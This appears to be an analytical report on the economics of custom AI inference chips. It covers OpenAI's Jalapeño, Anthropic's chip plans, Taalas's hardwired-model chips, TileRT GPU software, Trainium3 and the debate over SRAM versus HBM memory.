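Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in its first published results, and almost the same number per dollar. Nvidia used speculative decoding in those results and OpenAI did not. Shan and colleagues say the technique cuts the cost of a token by a factor of three to five, so Jalapeño could become much cheaper than Rubin if OpenAI gets it working well. Until then, the saving per chip is close to zero, so OpenAI cannot recover the design cost however many chips it uses.

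Jalapeño generated 694 tokens a second for one user on Kimi K2.5, while Cerebras's SRAM-based wafers have reached 981 on the model's successor, K2.6. The tests were different, but a chip with ordinary HBM now seems to offer much of the speed for which Cerebras's customers pay extra.

OpenAI planned to start installing Jalapeño by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expected most of the output to come at the end of 2027. The next goal is to install 100 megawatts. A rack of 128 chips and the rack of ordinary processors that controls it together draw about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would run about 80,000 chips. Divided among that many chips, a design cost of $500 million would come to $6,250 per chip, and $1 billion would come to $12,500.

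The first installations may not cover the cost of designing the chip, but OpenAI expects many more. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Broadcom to co-develop 10GW of custom AI chips* describes an October 2025 agreement for 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029. If one generation of chips made up one gigawatt of that, it would be 800,000 chips, and even a $1 billion design would add only $1,250 to the cost of each.

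For now, OpenAI will keep its Jalapeño chips for itself. It told reporters that it would be busy with Jalapeño for a long time, but left open a wider release (Roach, 2026, *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use*). Other companies can therefore use Jalapeño only by paying OpenAI for tokens. OpenAI says it will also keep installing large numbers of Nvidia's chips.

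### Anthropic's plans

Anthropic is much further behind. In April 2026, Reuters' sources said only that it was considering a chip. Liu then reported in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* (The Information) that Anthropic had begun early work and talked to Samsung about manufacturing. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly explores custom chip manufacturing with Samsung*, there was no detailed design yet, and Anthropic was still deciding what the chip should do. It had hired experienced chip engineers, including Clive Chan, an early member of the chip teams at Tesla and OpenAI.

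On 14 July Zafar (2026), in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*, relayed a report that Samsung had won the contract to make chips for Anthropic. The headline also mentioned Samsung's 2-nanometre process. Neither company has confirmed the report. On 5 August Anthropic confirmed only that it was building an in-house team to design hardware and models together, so that Claude runs faster and more efficiently. It said chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD would remain central.

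If Anthropic began detailed work in August 2026 and moved at OpenAI's pace, it would reach tape-out about 16 months later and install its first chips about 13 months after that, in early 2029. It could install them sooner if the work started earlier than the reports suggest.

Anthropic's saving per chip may also be smaller than OpenAI's. Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs. Some of the chips it would replace were already designed to be cheaper than GPUs, so it would not save Nvidia's whole profit margin on those. But its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year in April, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so it can expect to use a large number of any chip it designs. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Confirms It Is Building An In-House Chip Team For Claude* describes the plan as a response to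 an industry-wide shortage of AI hardware.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google has designed its own chips the longest, starting with its first TPU. Its inference-oriented Ironwood chip has less than half the memory bandwidth of Jalapeño. Google also lets other companies use its TPUs, among them Anthropic, which in April reached a long-term agreement with Google and its design partner, Broadcom. This spreads the cost of each design over more chips than Google needs for its own products, much as Thompson and Spanuth expected of cloud companies.

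Microsoft said in late 2025 that it planned to rely more on its own silicon, made with Broadcom, according to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025). Shan and colleagues write that neither Microsoft's in-house chip programme, Maia, nor Meta's, MTIA, has got off the ground, although both are much older than OpenAI's. They say this in passing and give no production figures, so it is a judgement by well-informed outsiders. Microsoft and Meta could each pay for a $500 million design many times over. If the judgement is right, a company needs scale and money to make a useful chip, but they don't guarantee one.

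### What a company needs besides money

The break-even formula assumes that a company can use every chip it makes. An owner can move GPUs to other work when demand falls, but an in-house chip depends on private software that few others could use, so its owner has to keep it busy. OpenAI can do this by giving its own chips the steady part of its traffic and using other suppliers for the rest. A company whose demand comes in bursts, or whose calculations change every year, has too little steady work to do the same.

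Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño is a general inference chip, although many commentators had expected it to run only OpenAI's models well. OpenAI's advantage is that it controls its models, so it knows what they will look like in two years and can design them and the chip to fit each other. A company that serves open models has to wait for each release and then adapt. OpenAI itself had no software for the variant of attention that DeepSeek uses until it prepared for the benchmark.

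That adaptation takes skilled programmers. OpenAI writes the small programs that run on Jalapeño almost instruction by instruction, and some are about 3,000 lines long. It has its own programming language for this work and a simulator that predicts the hardware's speed to within 5%. Software changes more than doubled throughput at some speeds in less than two weeks, so a company without such a team could get half as much from the same chip.

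The chip also has to be made. Jalapeño needs TSMC's 3-nanometre process, HBM4 and CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining processor and memory in one package. The process and the memory are both scarce, and Nvidia buys both in enormous quantities. A new designer has to persuade suppliers to reserve capacity for a chip that doesn't exist yet. Samsung may appeal to Anthropic partly for this reason, since it offers a foundry outside TSMC and also makes HBM. (Shan and colleagues think that Samsung probably supplies the HBM for Jalapeño.)

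A design partner can fill some of the gaps. Broadcom reuses its own logic in chips for different customers, which saves time, and it already knows how to bring a design to production. In return it takes a profit, which Shan and colleagues describe as lower than Nvidia's but still high. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all work with Broadcom, and Amazon has used Marvell and Intel as well as TSMC. A company with a small order would be competing with some of the world's largest buyers for these firms' attention.

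Most companies spend too little on AI to justify designing a chip. Anthropic said in April that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year on its services. For a customer spending exactly $1 million a year, a $500 million chip design would cost as much as 500 years of those services. By the two-for-two rule, a company would need a yearly bill of at least $1 billion and a chip that halved it.

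### Whether AI-assisted design lowers the threshold

OpenAI used its own models to design Jalapeño. Its president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the time the models saved "was very surprising to us", All About Circuits reports. OpenAI says the models explored possible designs, shortened the cycle of testing and correction, and improved the arithmetic circuits. According to Shan and colleagues, the improved circuits made one type of arithmetic unit 8% smaller and another 10% smaller. These gains are modest, but useful because the chip is already as large as TSMC's equipment can print.

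The effect on software seems larger. With its coding tool Codex, OpenAI took two months to get three open models running well that it had not planned to support. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, programs written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by OpenAI's experts. Software can make up as much as half the cost of a first chip, so a saving here would matter more than a slightly smaller circuit.

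It's hard to tell how much of OpenAI's speed other companies could copy. Broadcom's reuse of existing logic also shortened the work, and Shan and colleagues also credit heavy spending and an exceptional team. OpenAI used a more powerful internal version of Codex, which it plans to offer to business customers. It has not published Jalapeño's design cost, so outsiders can't tell whether AI made the design cheaper or only faster.

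Even if AI did all the engineering for free, a company would still have to buy masks, which cost about $30 million a set at 5 nanometres. At a saving of $10,000 per chip, it would have to install 3,000 chips to recover that cost. That is about a seventeenth of the 50,000 chips in the first example, so designing a chip would make financial sense for many more companies. But 3,000 chips would still fill 375 servers of eight, enough to serve about 83,000 people at once by Pope's estimate. For companies with less work, Khazraee and colleagues recommended older processes such as 65 nanometres, where a mask set cost only $700,000. However, a chip made that way would use more power for each token and save less compared with a new GPU.

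Nvidia can use the same tools. If AI speeds up chip design for everyone, GPUs will improve faster too, and a company's own chip will have less time to earn back its cost. Better tools also remove one of the main reasons not to buy from a smaller supplier, the work of rewriting software for its chips. A company that can get a model running on unfamiliar hardware in a few weeks may find it much easier to buy from AMD or Cerebras than to design its own chip.

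## 2025 to 2026: chips built for a single model or architecture

OpenAI got three open models running well on Jalapeño, though it had not planned to support them. Two start-ups, Etched and Taalas, have given up some or all of that flexibility to make their chips faster and cheaper to run. Etched's chip runs only Transformers, and each Taalas chip runs only one model.

### A chip for Transformers only

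A GPU uses much of its circuitry and power to fetch and schedule instructions. Etched built the Transformer's sequence of operations into the circuits of its Sohu chip, leaving more room for arithmetic. The owner can load the weights of any Transformer, so TrendForce's *Inference Economy Arrives* (2026) rates Sohu as more flexible than Taalas's chips.

Sohu still has to read those weights from memory for every token, so memory bandwidth limits its decode speed. The extra arithmetic units help most in prefill and in large batches. Liu and colleagues add that reading a weight typically takes several times as much energy as calculating with it, even when the weight is in SRAM, and a chip like Sohu still uses that energy.

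Etched also has to guess how Transformers will change. DeepSeek's variant of attention, for example, needed new software on Jalapeño. A designer who builds one form of attention into the circuits may not be able to add another later.

### How Taalas turns weights into wiring

Three former engineers of the chip company Tenstorrent founded Taalas in Toronto in 2023. Taalas removed the step of reading weights. It uses mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents depend on the metal pattern the factory prints. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), the founders say that a single transistor both stores a four-bit weight and multiplies by it. They have kept the method secret.

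The published figures for Taalas's first chip, HC1, fit this description. HC1 has 53 billion transistors and holds a model with 8 billion weights, or fewer than seven transistors per weight, even counting those used for everything else on the chip. A standard SRAM cell needs six transistors to store one bit, so storing a three-bit weight in SRAM would take 18, not counting the transistors needed for arithmetic.

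Taalas changes only two metal layers of its design to make a chip for a different model. It says it can go from a new set of weights to working cards in two months. Paresh Kharya, its vice president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as ordering customised chips for it in reasonable volumes.

After manufacture, nobody can change the weights. The owner can still choose how much text the model handles at once, and can fine-tune the model with low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small sets of extra weights that the chip keeps in SRAM. For an input x, the chip then calculates:

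output = W × x + B × (A × x)

W is the hardwired matrix, and A and B are two thin matrices that the owner can replace. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, a common setting, A and B together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Those weights are enough to teach the model a company's vocabulary or a particular task, but not to make a small model much better.

Chip area limits how much of a model fits on one chip. HC1 measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest pattern TSMC can print, and has room for 8 billion weights. Taalas expects to fit 20 billion on its next generation. At that density, DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, would need 34 chips, and a trillion-weight model would need 50. Each chip holds a different part of the model, so each needs its own version of the two metal layers.

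Taalas has simulated DeepSeek R1 on a group of chips and reports about 12,000 tokens a second for one user, according to kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*. That is about 83 microseconds per token, so if 34 chips work in turn, each has about 2.5 microseconds to do its part and pass the result on. With the 5-microsecond network delay of Cerebras's CS-3, passing results between chips would alone limit the speed to about 5,900 tokens a second, so the simulated speed depends on very fast connections between chips.

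### HC1's speed and AMD's purchase

Taalas introduced HC1 in February 2026, running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The company reported 16,960 tokens a second for one user, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. The table gives the speeds that heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* and TrendForce report for other hardware on the same model.

| Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Who measured it |
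|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 230 | Nvidia |
| Nvidia B200 | about 350 | Taalas |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis |
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | Taalas |

Taalas measured its own chip, but heise online got almost 16,000 tokens a second from the company's public chatbot, so the speed is real. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer takes about a sixteenth of a second.

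The Taalas chip gives somewhat worse answers than a GPU running the same model, because it stores most weights in three bits and others in six. In his announcement of the chip, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, chief executive Bajic admits that this lowers quality but does not say by how much. He says the next generation will use a standard four-bit format.

Taalas also estimates that a million tokens cost 0.75 cents on HC1 and 3.79 cents on a B200 set up for throughput, according to TrendForce. This fivefold saving is smaller than the 48-fold speed advantage because a GPU serves many users at once. kaitchup calls HC1 13 times cheaper than Cerebras, which charged 10 cents for the same model, but that compares Taalas's estimated cost with Cerebras's selling price.

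Bajic planned a mid-sized reasoning model for the spring and a leading large model on second-generation chips for the winter. Taalas's product page lists only one chip, HC1, which the company calls a technology demonstrator. In August, SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) still described HC1 as a test chip.

By then AMD (2026) had agreed to buy Taalas. AMD plans to build Taalas's technology into its future accelerators and to sell systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs, but it named no customers and gave no product date. It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions that Taalas has yet to meet, according to AMD's quarterly filing as reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). The guaranteed $1.5 billion is a small fraction of the roughly $20 billion that Nvidia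 paid for Groq's technology and staff. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* suggests that AMD also wanted Taalas's two-month process for turning a model into a chip.

### A hardwired system for a larger model

In 2025, Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposed a hardwired system for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which has 15 times as many weights as HC1's model. They laid out the chips in detail and simulated the system, but did not manufacture the chips.

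The obvious method is to give every weight its own small multiplying circuit. Each circuit takes more than 200 transistors, and a 5-nanometre chip fits about 138 million transistors in a square millimetre:

120 billion weights × 200 transistors ÷ 138 million ≈ 174,000 mm²

That is more than 200 of the largest possible chips, each with different weights and therefore a different set of masks. At $30 million a set, the masks alone would cost about $6 billion.

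Liu and colleagues cut the area by doing fewer multiplications. A four-bit weight can have only 16 different values, while each output in this model is a sum of 2,880 inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Many inputs therefore share the same weight, and the circuit can add those inputs together before multiplying:

3a + 5b + 3c + 5d = 3 × (a + c) + 5 × (b + d)

The design replaces 2,880 multiplications with 16. The wiring determines which group each input joins, so the weights are stored only in the wiring pattern. The whole model then fits on 16 chips.

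To save on masks, the designers put those wires in the upper metal layers, which a factory can print with older and cheaper equipment. The 16 chips share 60 of their 70 masks, including all the most expensive ones. Liu and colleagues' totals imply that the shared masks cost about $27.7 million once and that each chip's own masks cost about $2.3 million:

$27.7 million + 16 × $2.3 million ≈ $65 million

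Sixteen complete sets would cost $480 million. The total estimate is $184 million, including $119 million for wafers, testing, packaging, licences, design tools and services. Replacing the weights later would cost about $44 million. The new model would need the same dimensions as the old one, because Liu and colleagues leave changes in dimensions for future work.

The chips still read users' KV caches from SRAM and HBM. In the simulation, the system produces about 250,000 tokens a second for up to 216 users, or about 1,160 per user. Artificial Analysis measured a faster 1,790 tokens a second per user for Cerebras on the same model.

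Liu and colleagues calculate that over three years, with new weights every year, their design produces 8.57 times as many tokens per dollar as a cluster of 10,000 H100s. The result depends on two questionable choices:

- They credit each H100 with only 45 tokens a second. At $2 an hour, a million tokens would then cost about $12, yet the median price of this model's output in August 2026 was about $0.60. To cover its rent at that price, an H100 would have to produce more than 900 tokens a second. The hardwired design loses its advantage at about 390.
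- They write that they assume a single system, but the output and power in their cost table are those of eight. With one system the advantage shrinks from 8.57 times to 1.07, even if each H100 produces only 45 tokens a second.

### How long the chips must stay in service

A company recovers the design cost of an ordinary in-house chip over the life of the hardware, but a hardwired chip is useful only as long as people want its model. The table spreads the $184 million over three periods, assuming one system runs continuously at full capacity. The last column shows how many full systems would bring the design cost down to $0.60 per million tokens, the median selling price.

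| Time in service | Cost per month | Cost per million tokens, one system | Systems needed to reach $0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $30.7 million | $46.70 | 78 |
| 12 months | $15.3 million | $23.30 | 39 |
| 36 months | $5.1 million | $7.80 | 13 |

The real numbers of systems would be higher, because the calculation treats every extra system as free. Even so, 39 systems produce almost 10 million tokens a second, about 8% of the worldwide output of Google's Gemini models, based on Reiner Pope's traffic estimate. Manufacturing time also shortens the period in which the chips can be used. If the chips arrived two months after the release of a model that people used for six months, the cost per million tokens for one system would rise from about $47 to $70.

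Liu and colleagues assume that a model stays in production for about three years, with GPT-4 as their example, and that its weights change once a year. Leading models now change much faster. Anthropic was selling Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and had released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 by 24 July. Since August, OpenAI's Ultrafast service has gone from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The Next Platform argued in February that the time between major releases was getting longer, but these dates do not support that. It also argued that users become attached to particular models, as SemiAnalysis's engineers did to Opus 4.6, but a few months of continued use is too short to recover the cost of a chip.

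Open models stay available longer. Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024 (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*), so it was 19 months old when HC1 appeared, and Cerebras was still selling access to it. Sixteen services offered GPT-OSS 120B in August 2026, a year after its release. But a provider with GPUs can keep an old model available at little cost, so its presence on a price list is weak evidence of heavy use.

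### Where a hardwired chip makes sense

A small model is cheaper to hardwire than a large one. Liu and colleagues estimate $38 million for an 8-billion-weight model at 5 nanometres, and Taalas spent only $30 million on research and development up to the launch of HC1, which uses a 6-nanometre process. But tokens from small models sell for very little. At 10 cents per million tokens, a provider would have to sell 380 trillion tokens to take in $38 million. At HC1's speed for a single user, generating them would keep about 710 cards busy for a year, or 237 for three years. Later models would need fewer sales to cover their cost, because Taalas changes only two of the chip's layers for each new model.

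TrendForce expects hardwired chips to suit services that need very fast answers, and closed installations where privacy matters, the model rarely changes and the owner knows how much capacity it needs. HC1 needs no HBM or liquid cooling, and a server with ten cards draws about 2.5 kilowatts, so a company could put one in an ordinary air-cooled rack. TrendForce still expects GPUs to dominate wherever providers run many different models.

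A hardwired chip might also draft tokens for a large model that runs on GPUs, although AMD has not said it plans to do this. HC1 produces a token in about 0.06 milliseconds. In the earlier example of speculative decoding, the large model needs 5 milliseconds per step and accepts half the guesses. Drafting at HC1's speed would raise the large model's output from 200 to about 370 tokens a second, compared with 310 using Groq's chips. The owner might be able to adjust the draft model with a LoRA when the large model changes, which would keep the chip useful for longer.

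The KV cache is the main obstacle for coding agents. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 13 GB of cache for 96,000 tokens, the median length of the coding requests SemiAnalysis collected. If a chip the size of HC1 had as much SRAM per square millimetre as Cerebras's wafer, it would hold only about 0.8 GB. Taalas could compress the cache or add outside memory, as Liu and colleagues do with HBM, but HBM would bring back some of the cost and complexity that Taalas set out to avoid.

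## August to November 2026: faster GPUs and the risk of obsolescence

A company that buys chips made for fast inference risks ordinary chips catching up while it still owns the machines. Between August and November 2026, ordinary chips partly caught up. New software tripled the speed at which Nvidia's GPUs could serve a single user of one large model, and Amazon's Trainium3, an HBM chip that also trains models, proved cheaper per token than Nvidia's GB300 racks. Both results weaken the case for specialised inference hardware, because owners of these more general chips can also use them for other work.

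### One long program instead of thousands of short ones

A GPU runs a model as a series of many small programs called kernels. The server waits for all the GPU's units to finish one kernel before launching the next, and each kernel writes its results to HBM, where the next has to read them back. These delays matter little when hundreds of users share every step, but they take up most of the time when there is only one user. Newer GPUs don't remove them. Shan and colleagues point out that memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation, while the delay in reading memory has not improved at all.

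TileRT, an open-source program for Nvidia GPUs, removes most of the pauses. Before the model runs, it compiles all of decode into a single kernel, which the server launches once and which stays on the GPU. Inside the kernel, TileRT splits the data into small blocks, called tiles, and gives groups of threads different jobs. While one group fetches the next tiles from memory, another multiplies the current ones and a third exchanges results with the other GPUs. Results mostly pass between operations through the GPU's on-chip memory rather than HBM.

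TileRT also gives whole GPUs different jobs. The model GLM-5.1 uses a form of attention that first selects the earlier tokens that matter. In a server of eight GPUs, TileRT has one GPU select these tokens while the other seven do the attention arithmetic. Conventional software would have all eight do both, and they would spend time waiting for each other.

### The InferenceX test

In August, SemiAnalysis ran its InferenceX benchmark on TileRT with help from TileRT's developers. The test used GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion weights, and ran decode on one server with eight B200 GPUs. The table gives tokens per second for one user.

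| Software | Bytes per weight | Prompt of 8,000 tokens | Prompt of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TileRT on eight B200s | 1 | 340 | 494 |
| Best conventional result | 1 | 114 | 136 |
| Best conventional result | 0.5 | 181 | 256 |

The conventional result of 181 came from a 72-GPU GB300 rack using multi-token prediction and the smaller weights. TileRT was 1.9 times as fast on a single server of older GPUs.

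The speed of 494 tokens a second is still far below the limit set by memory bandwidth. At one byte per weight, the model reads 42 GB per token, and eight B200s together read 64 TB/s, which would allow about 1,520 tokens a second. Each token now takes about 2 milliseconds, of which reading the weights takes only about 0.7. TileRT does not yet support half-byte weights. If it did, and only the reading became faster, the speed would rise to about 590 tokens a second at most.

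TileRT also sacrifices throughput for speed, because it serves one request at a time on each decode server. Counting prompt and answer tokens together, it processed 160 tokens a second per GPU, compared with about 240 for a GB300 system serving 12 requests at 154 tokens a second each. TileRT therefore gave up a third of the throughput for 2.2 times the speed. But the GB300 was already running at a setting that favoured speed over throughput. In another of SemiAnalysis's tests, GPUs that gave each user only 25 tokens a second produced about 5,900 tokens a second each. The two tests may differ in other ways, but a provider that moves from ordinary speeds to TileRT probably loses far more than a third of its throughput.

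The cost is easier to estimate for a company that wants this speed for its own developers. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a newer SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays real coding sessions. The median answer has 444 tokens, and the median pause before the agent's next request, mostly spent running a tool, is 3.84 seconds. TileRT would write such an answer in 1.3 seconds, so about four agents could share a server by taking turns. Deloitte puts the price of an eight-GPU server at $300,000 to $500,000, so the equipment would cost roughly $100,000 per agent, not counting the GPUs that do the prefill.

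A provider that already owns thousands of GPUs can assign the same server to fast inference temporarily. Its ordinary serving software does the prefill for all requests, then sends urgent ones to servers running TileRT and the rest to conventional servers. The Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai sell fast versions of their models this way, and according to Shan and colleagues, neither bought new chips to do so.

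### What the software cannot copy

Shan and colleagues compare TileRT with the chips of Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, whose designers found the same problem years earlier and solved it in hardware. SambaNova, for instance, arranges its processing units to follow the model's sequence of operations. TileRT imitates such methods on a chip not built for them, which takes a great deal of programming. Software can bring a GPU closer to its HBM's bandwidth limit but cannot raise that limit. Eight B200s can read the 70 GB of a 70-billion-weight model at most 914 times a second, whereas memory bandwidth hardly limits Cerebras's wafers.

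TileRT has to be adapted to every new model, which is also the main weakness of specialised chips. In August it supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and an unreleased version of Xiaomi's model. A new form of attention makes much of the compiled schedule useless. By the time SemiAnalysis published its results, InferenceX had retired GLM-5.1 as a generation old. AI coding agents speed up the tuning of familiar patterns, but new patterns still need an expert, and a single long kernel is harder to analyse than many short ones.

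The test used one prompt and one answer at a time. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* lists the next steps as tests with real agent sessions, in which the prefill servers would ideally send only the new text at each turn, and then tests with two, four and eight requests at once. Until someone publishes those results, outsiders cannot tell how quickly TileRT's advantage fades as more users share a server.

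### Trainium3 and the cost of ordinary tokens

Much inference work does not need 300 tokens a second, and for that work the choice of hardware depends on the cost per token. In late November Amazon submitted its Trainium3 chip to AgentX for the first time. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) report in *AWS Challenger* that, at every speed per user, it delivered more performance per dollar than every other accelerator in the benchmark except Nvidia's Vera Rubin. They based this on the total cost of owning the hardware, not the price Amazon charges to rent it.

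The size of Trainium3's lead depends on the setting. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 and B300 and AMD's MI355X, and describes the figures as a preview. *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports a lead of only 4%, and says that the GB300 started its answers sooner. Both systems ran a GLM model with 744 billion weights at half a byte each.

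Chen and colleagues attribute the result partly to Amazon's low manufacturing costs and partly to the chip's design. Nvidia adapted a graphics chip to neural networks over several generations, while Amazon designed Trainium around tiles from the start. Special engines move the tiles between HBM and on-chip memory. In SemiAnalysis's own low-level tests, these engines reached the full speed of the HBM even when each transfer was small, which Nvidia's GPUs could not do. Amazon's engineers helped to explain the chip and check these tests, and Amazon supplied the AgentX results, so the figures show how the chip performs when experts use it.

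Trainium3 can be used for training as well as inference. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, tried it for training and liked it, although they hit several bugs and thought its software far less mature than Nvidia's. Anthropic uses it both to serve Claude and to generate the practice answers for reinforcement learning. A new inference chip that is only moderately fast would struggle to compete with a chip like this, whose owner can recover its cost from both training and inference. The new chip would have to be much cheaper than Trainium3 or run at speeds that HBM cannot reach.

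### The argument that SRAM is not enough

Ma and Patterson made a more basic case against SRAM-based chips in January 2026. They argued that decode is limited by memory and by the delay in sending data between chips, and that the industry had been improving the wrong things. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold on one standard measure, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The capacity of ordinary DRAM chips is also growing more slowly. It used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling will take more than ten.

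The delay between chips matters because a large model no longer fits on one chip. Companies designed their chip networks for training, in which chips exchange large amounts of data and a short delay at the start does little harm. In decode, the messages are small and frequent, so the delay can last longer than the transfer itself. Ma and Patterson think that using SRAM to increase bandwidth made the shortage of memory capacity worse. With less memory on each chip, a model needs more chips, which send more messages.

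Their first proposed remedy is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, the way HBM stacks DRAM. One stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for HBM4, and have the same read bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s. Flash takes microseconds to start a read and wears out with repeated writing, so it would suit weights, which do not change during inference, but not KV caches.

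An accelerator with four flash stacks and four of HBM could hold about 2 TB of weights. That would be enough for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose 800 GB of weights would otherwise need at least three chips with eight HBM4 stacks each. The model uses 49 billion weights per token, or 24.5 GB. Four flash stacks would take 3.7 milliseconds to read them, limiting one user to about 270 tokens a second. Flash would make large models cheaper to store, but a provider would still have to spread them over many chips to give fast answers.

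The other remedies deal with speed:

- Small processors on a separate die close to the memory could read two to five times as much data per watt. Ma and Patterson prefer this to putting the processors inside the memory die, where software would have to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB.
- Stacking memory and logic on top of each other shortens the path further. Logic built into the base of an HBM stack would use a half to a third of the power at the same bandwidth, though heat is hard to remove from a stack.
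- Faster links would come from networks with fewer hops, switches that add up partial results on the way, and chips that store small incoming messages directly in SRAM. Ma and Patterson even suggest that a model could use an old result when a message arrives late, if the answer remains good enough.

Suppliers have brought out new SRAM-based systems since then, and these answer the second half of the argument better than the first. Cerebras cut the delay between wafers to as little as 2 microseconds in the CS-4, and Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots*, relays the company's claim of more than 4,400 tokens a second per user on GPT-OSS 120B. The capacity problem remains. The CS-4's wafer has no more memory than the one before, and Nvidia and Cerebras both now pair their fast chips with GPUs that have HBM. That amounts to agreeing with Ma and Patterson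 that SRAM alone is insufficient, though a second chip with HBM is not among their four remedies. (Nvidia plans to stack extra SRAM on a later Groq chip, which is close to their idea of stacking.)

Cerebras has published one measurement of pairing its wafers with GPUs. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports that when AMD GPUs took over the prefill for GPT-OSS 120B on 14 November, the system produced five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed for each user. For this to happen, the wafers must have been spending at least four-fifths of their capacity on prompts before. The measurement covers a few hours of traffic on one fairly small model, whose weights fit on two wafers at half a byte per weight. Even with GPUs handling the prefill, the wafers would have to hold all the weights of a trillion-weight model.

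### A ratio fixed on the day of purchase

Separated inference saves money only if the buyer installs the right number of machines of each kind. The number depends on the requests:

prefill machines ÷ decode machines = (new prompt tokens ÷ prefill speed) ÷ (answer tokens ÷ decode speed)

New prompt tokens are those whose results aren't already in the KV cache. An agent sends its whole history with every request, so the system can reuse results for most of the prompt if they are still cached. Suppose a prefill machine processes 100,000 new tokens a second and a decode machine writes 10,000 a second across all its users. The table shows how many prefill machines a buyer would need for each decode machine.

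| Request | New prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Prefill machines per decode machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, long reasoning | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.01 |
| Document and summary | 8,000 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Agent, 96% of the prompt in the cache | 5,000 | 444 | 1.1 |
| Agent, 6% of the prompt in the cache | 134,000 | 444 | 30 |

The last two rows show the same request, the median one in the AgentX data, with 142,000 prompt tokens, but the software differs. When AMD's engineers changed which parts of the cache their serving program kept for DeepSeek V4, the share of prompt text found in the cache rose from 5.6% to 96.45% on the same recorded sessions, according to Quilici and colleagues. This cut prefill work about 27-fold.

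If a company bought equal numbers of both machines to suit the conditions in the third row, and the cache then failed as in the fourth, its decode machines would be idle more than 95% of the time. An operator could switch GPUs between jobs within hours, but an operator with two kinds of chip has to order more of one kind, and Shan and colleagues expect that rearranging the racks and cables would take months.

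Using general-purpose chips for prefill reduces the risk. Cerebras lets buyers choose their own prefill chips, and if they choose GPUs, any surplus can do other work. Surplus wafers have no other use, because they are poor at prefill.

### Long requests fill the memory

Coding agents also send much longer requests than most designers of SRAM-based chips had planned for. In the sample of 432,000 requests that Xie and colleagues had collected by May, the median length was about 96,000 tokens. The requests totalled about 80 billion tokens, an average of around 185,000 each. The average was nearly twice the median because some requests were extremely long.

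The August median was 142,000 tokens in the 393 sessions that SemiAnalysis published, and 88,000 in the requests that its benchmark sent to DeepSeek V4. Of those requests, one in ten had more than 272,000 tokens and one in a hundred had more than 675,000. An ordinary company's requests may well be shorter, because SemiAnalysis recorded the published sessions in-house, where staff use agents heavily, and because Claude Code adds more of its own instructions than some rival tools do. But Xie and colleagues expect ordinary companies' requests to grow.

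According to Quilici and colleagues, a server with eight B300 GPUs running DeepSeek V4 Pro had room in its HBM for about 43 million tokens of cache, enough for about 450 requests of 96,000 tokens. Xie and colleagues estimate 256 requests for about 40 wafers. The wafers answer much faster but cost tens of times as much.

An agent's cache is also idle most of the time. At 1,000 tokens a second, the median answer takes 0.44 seconds, and then the agent runs a tool for several seconds while its cache occupies some of the most expensive memory available. Cerebras supplies each CS-3 with a companion server that can store caches in 6 TB of ordinary DRAM, but they must come back over the wafer's slow connection when the agent resumes.

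Model designers may ease the problem. Moonshot's Kimi K3 appears to use, in three of every four attention layers, a method that compresses the text so far into a state of fixed size. The saving is smaller in practice because serving software keeps copies of that state at intervals to reuse earlier work. But K3 also has 2.8 trillion weights, almost three times as many as K2 had a year earlier. At half a byte each, the weights alone would fill 32 wafers. A company that had bought only enough SRAM for K2 could not run K3 at all, whereas a company with spare GPUs could use some of them to run it.

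### The SRAM makers' reply

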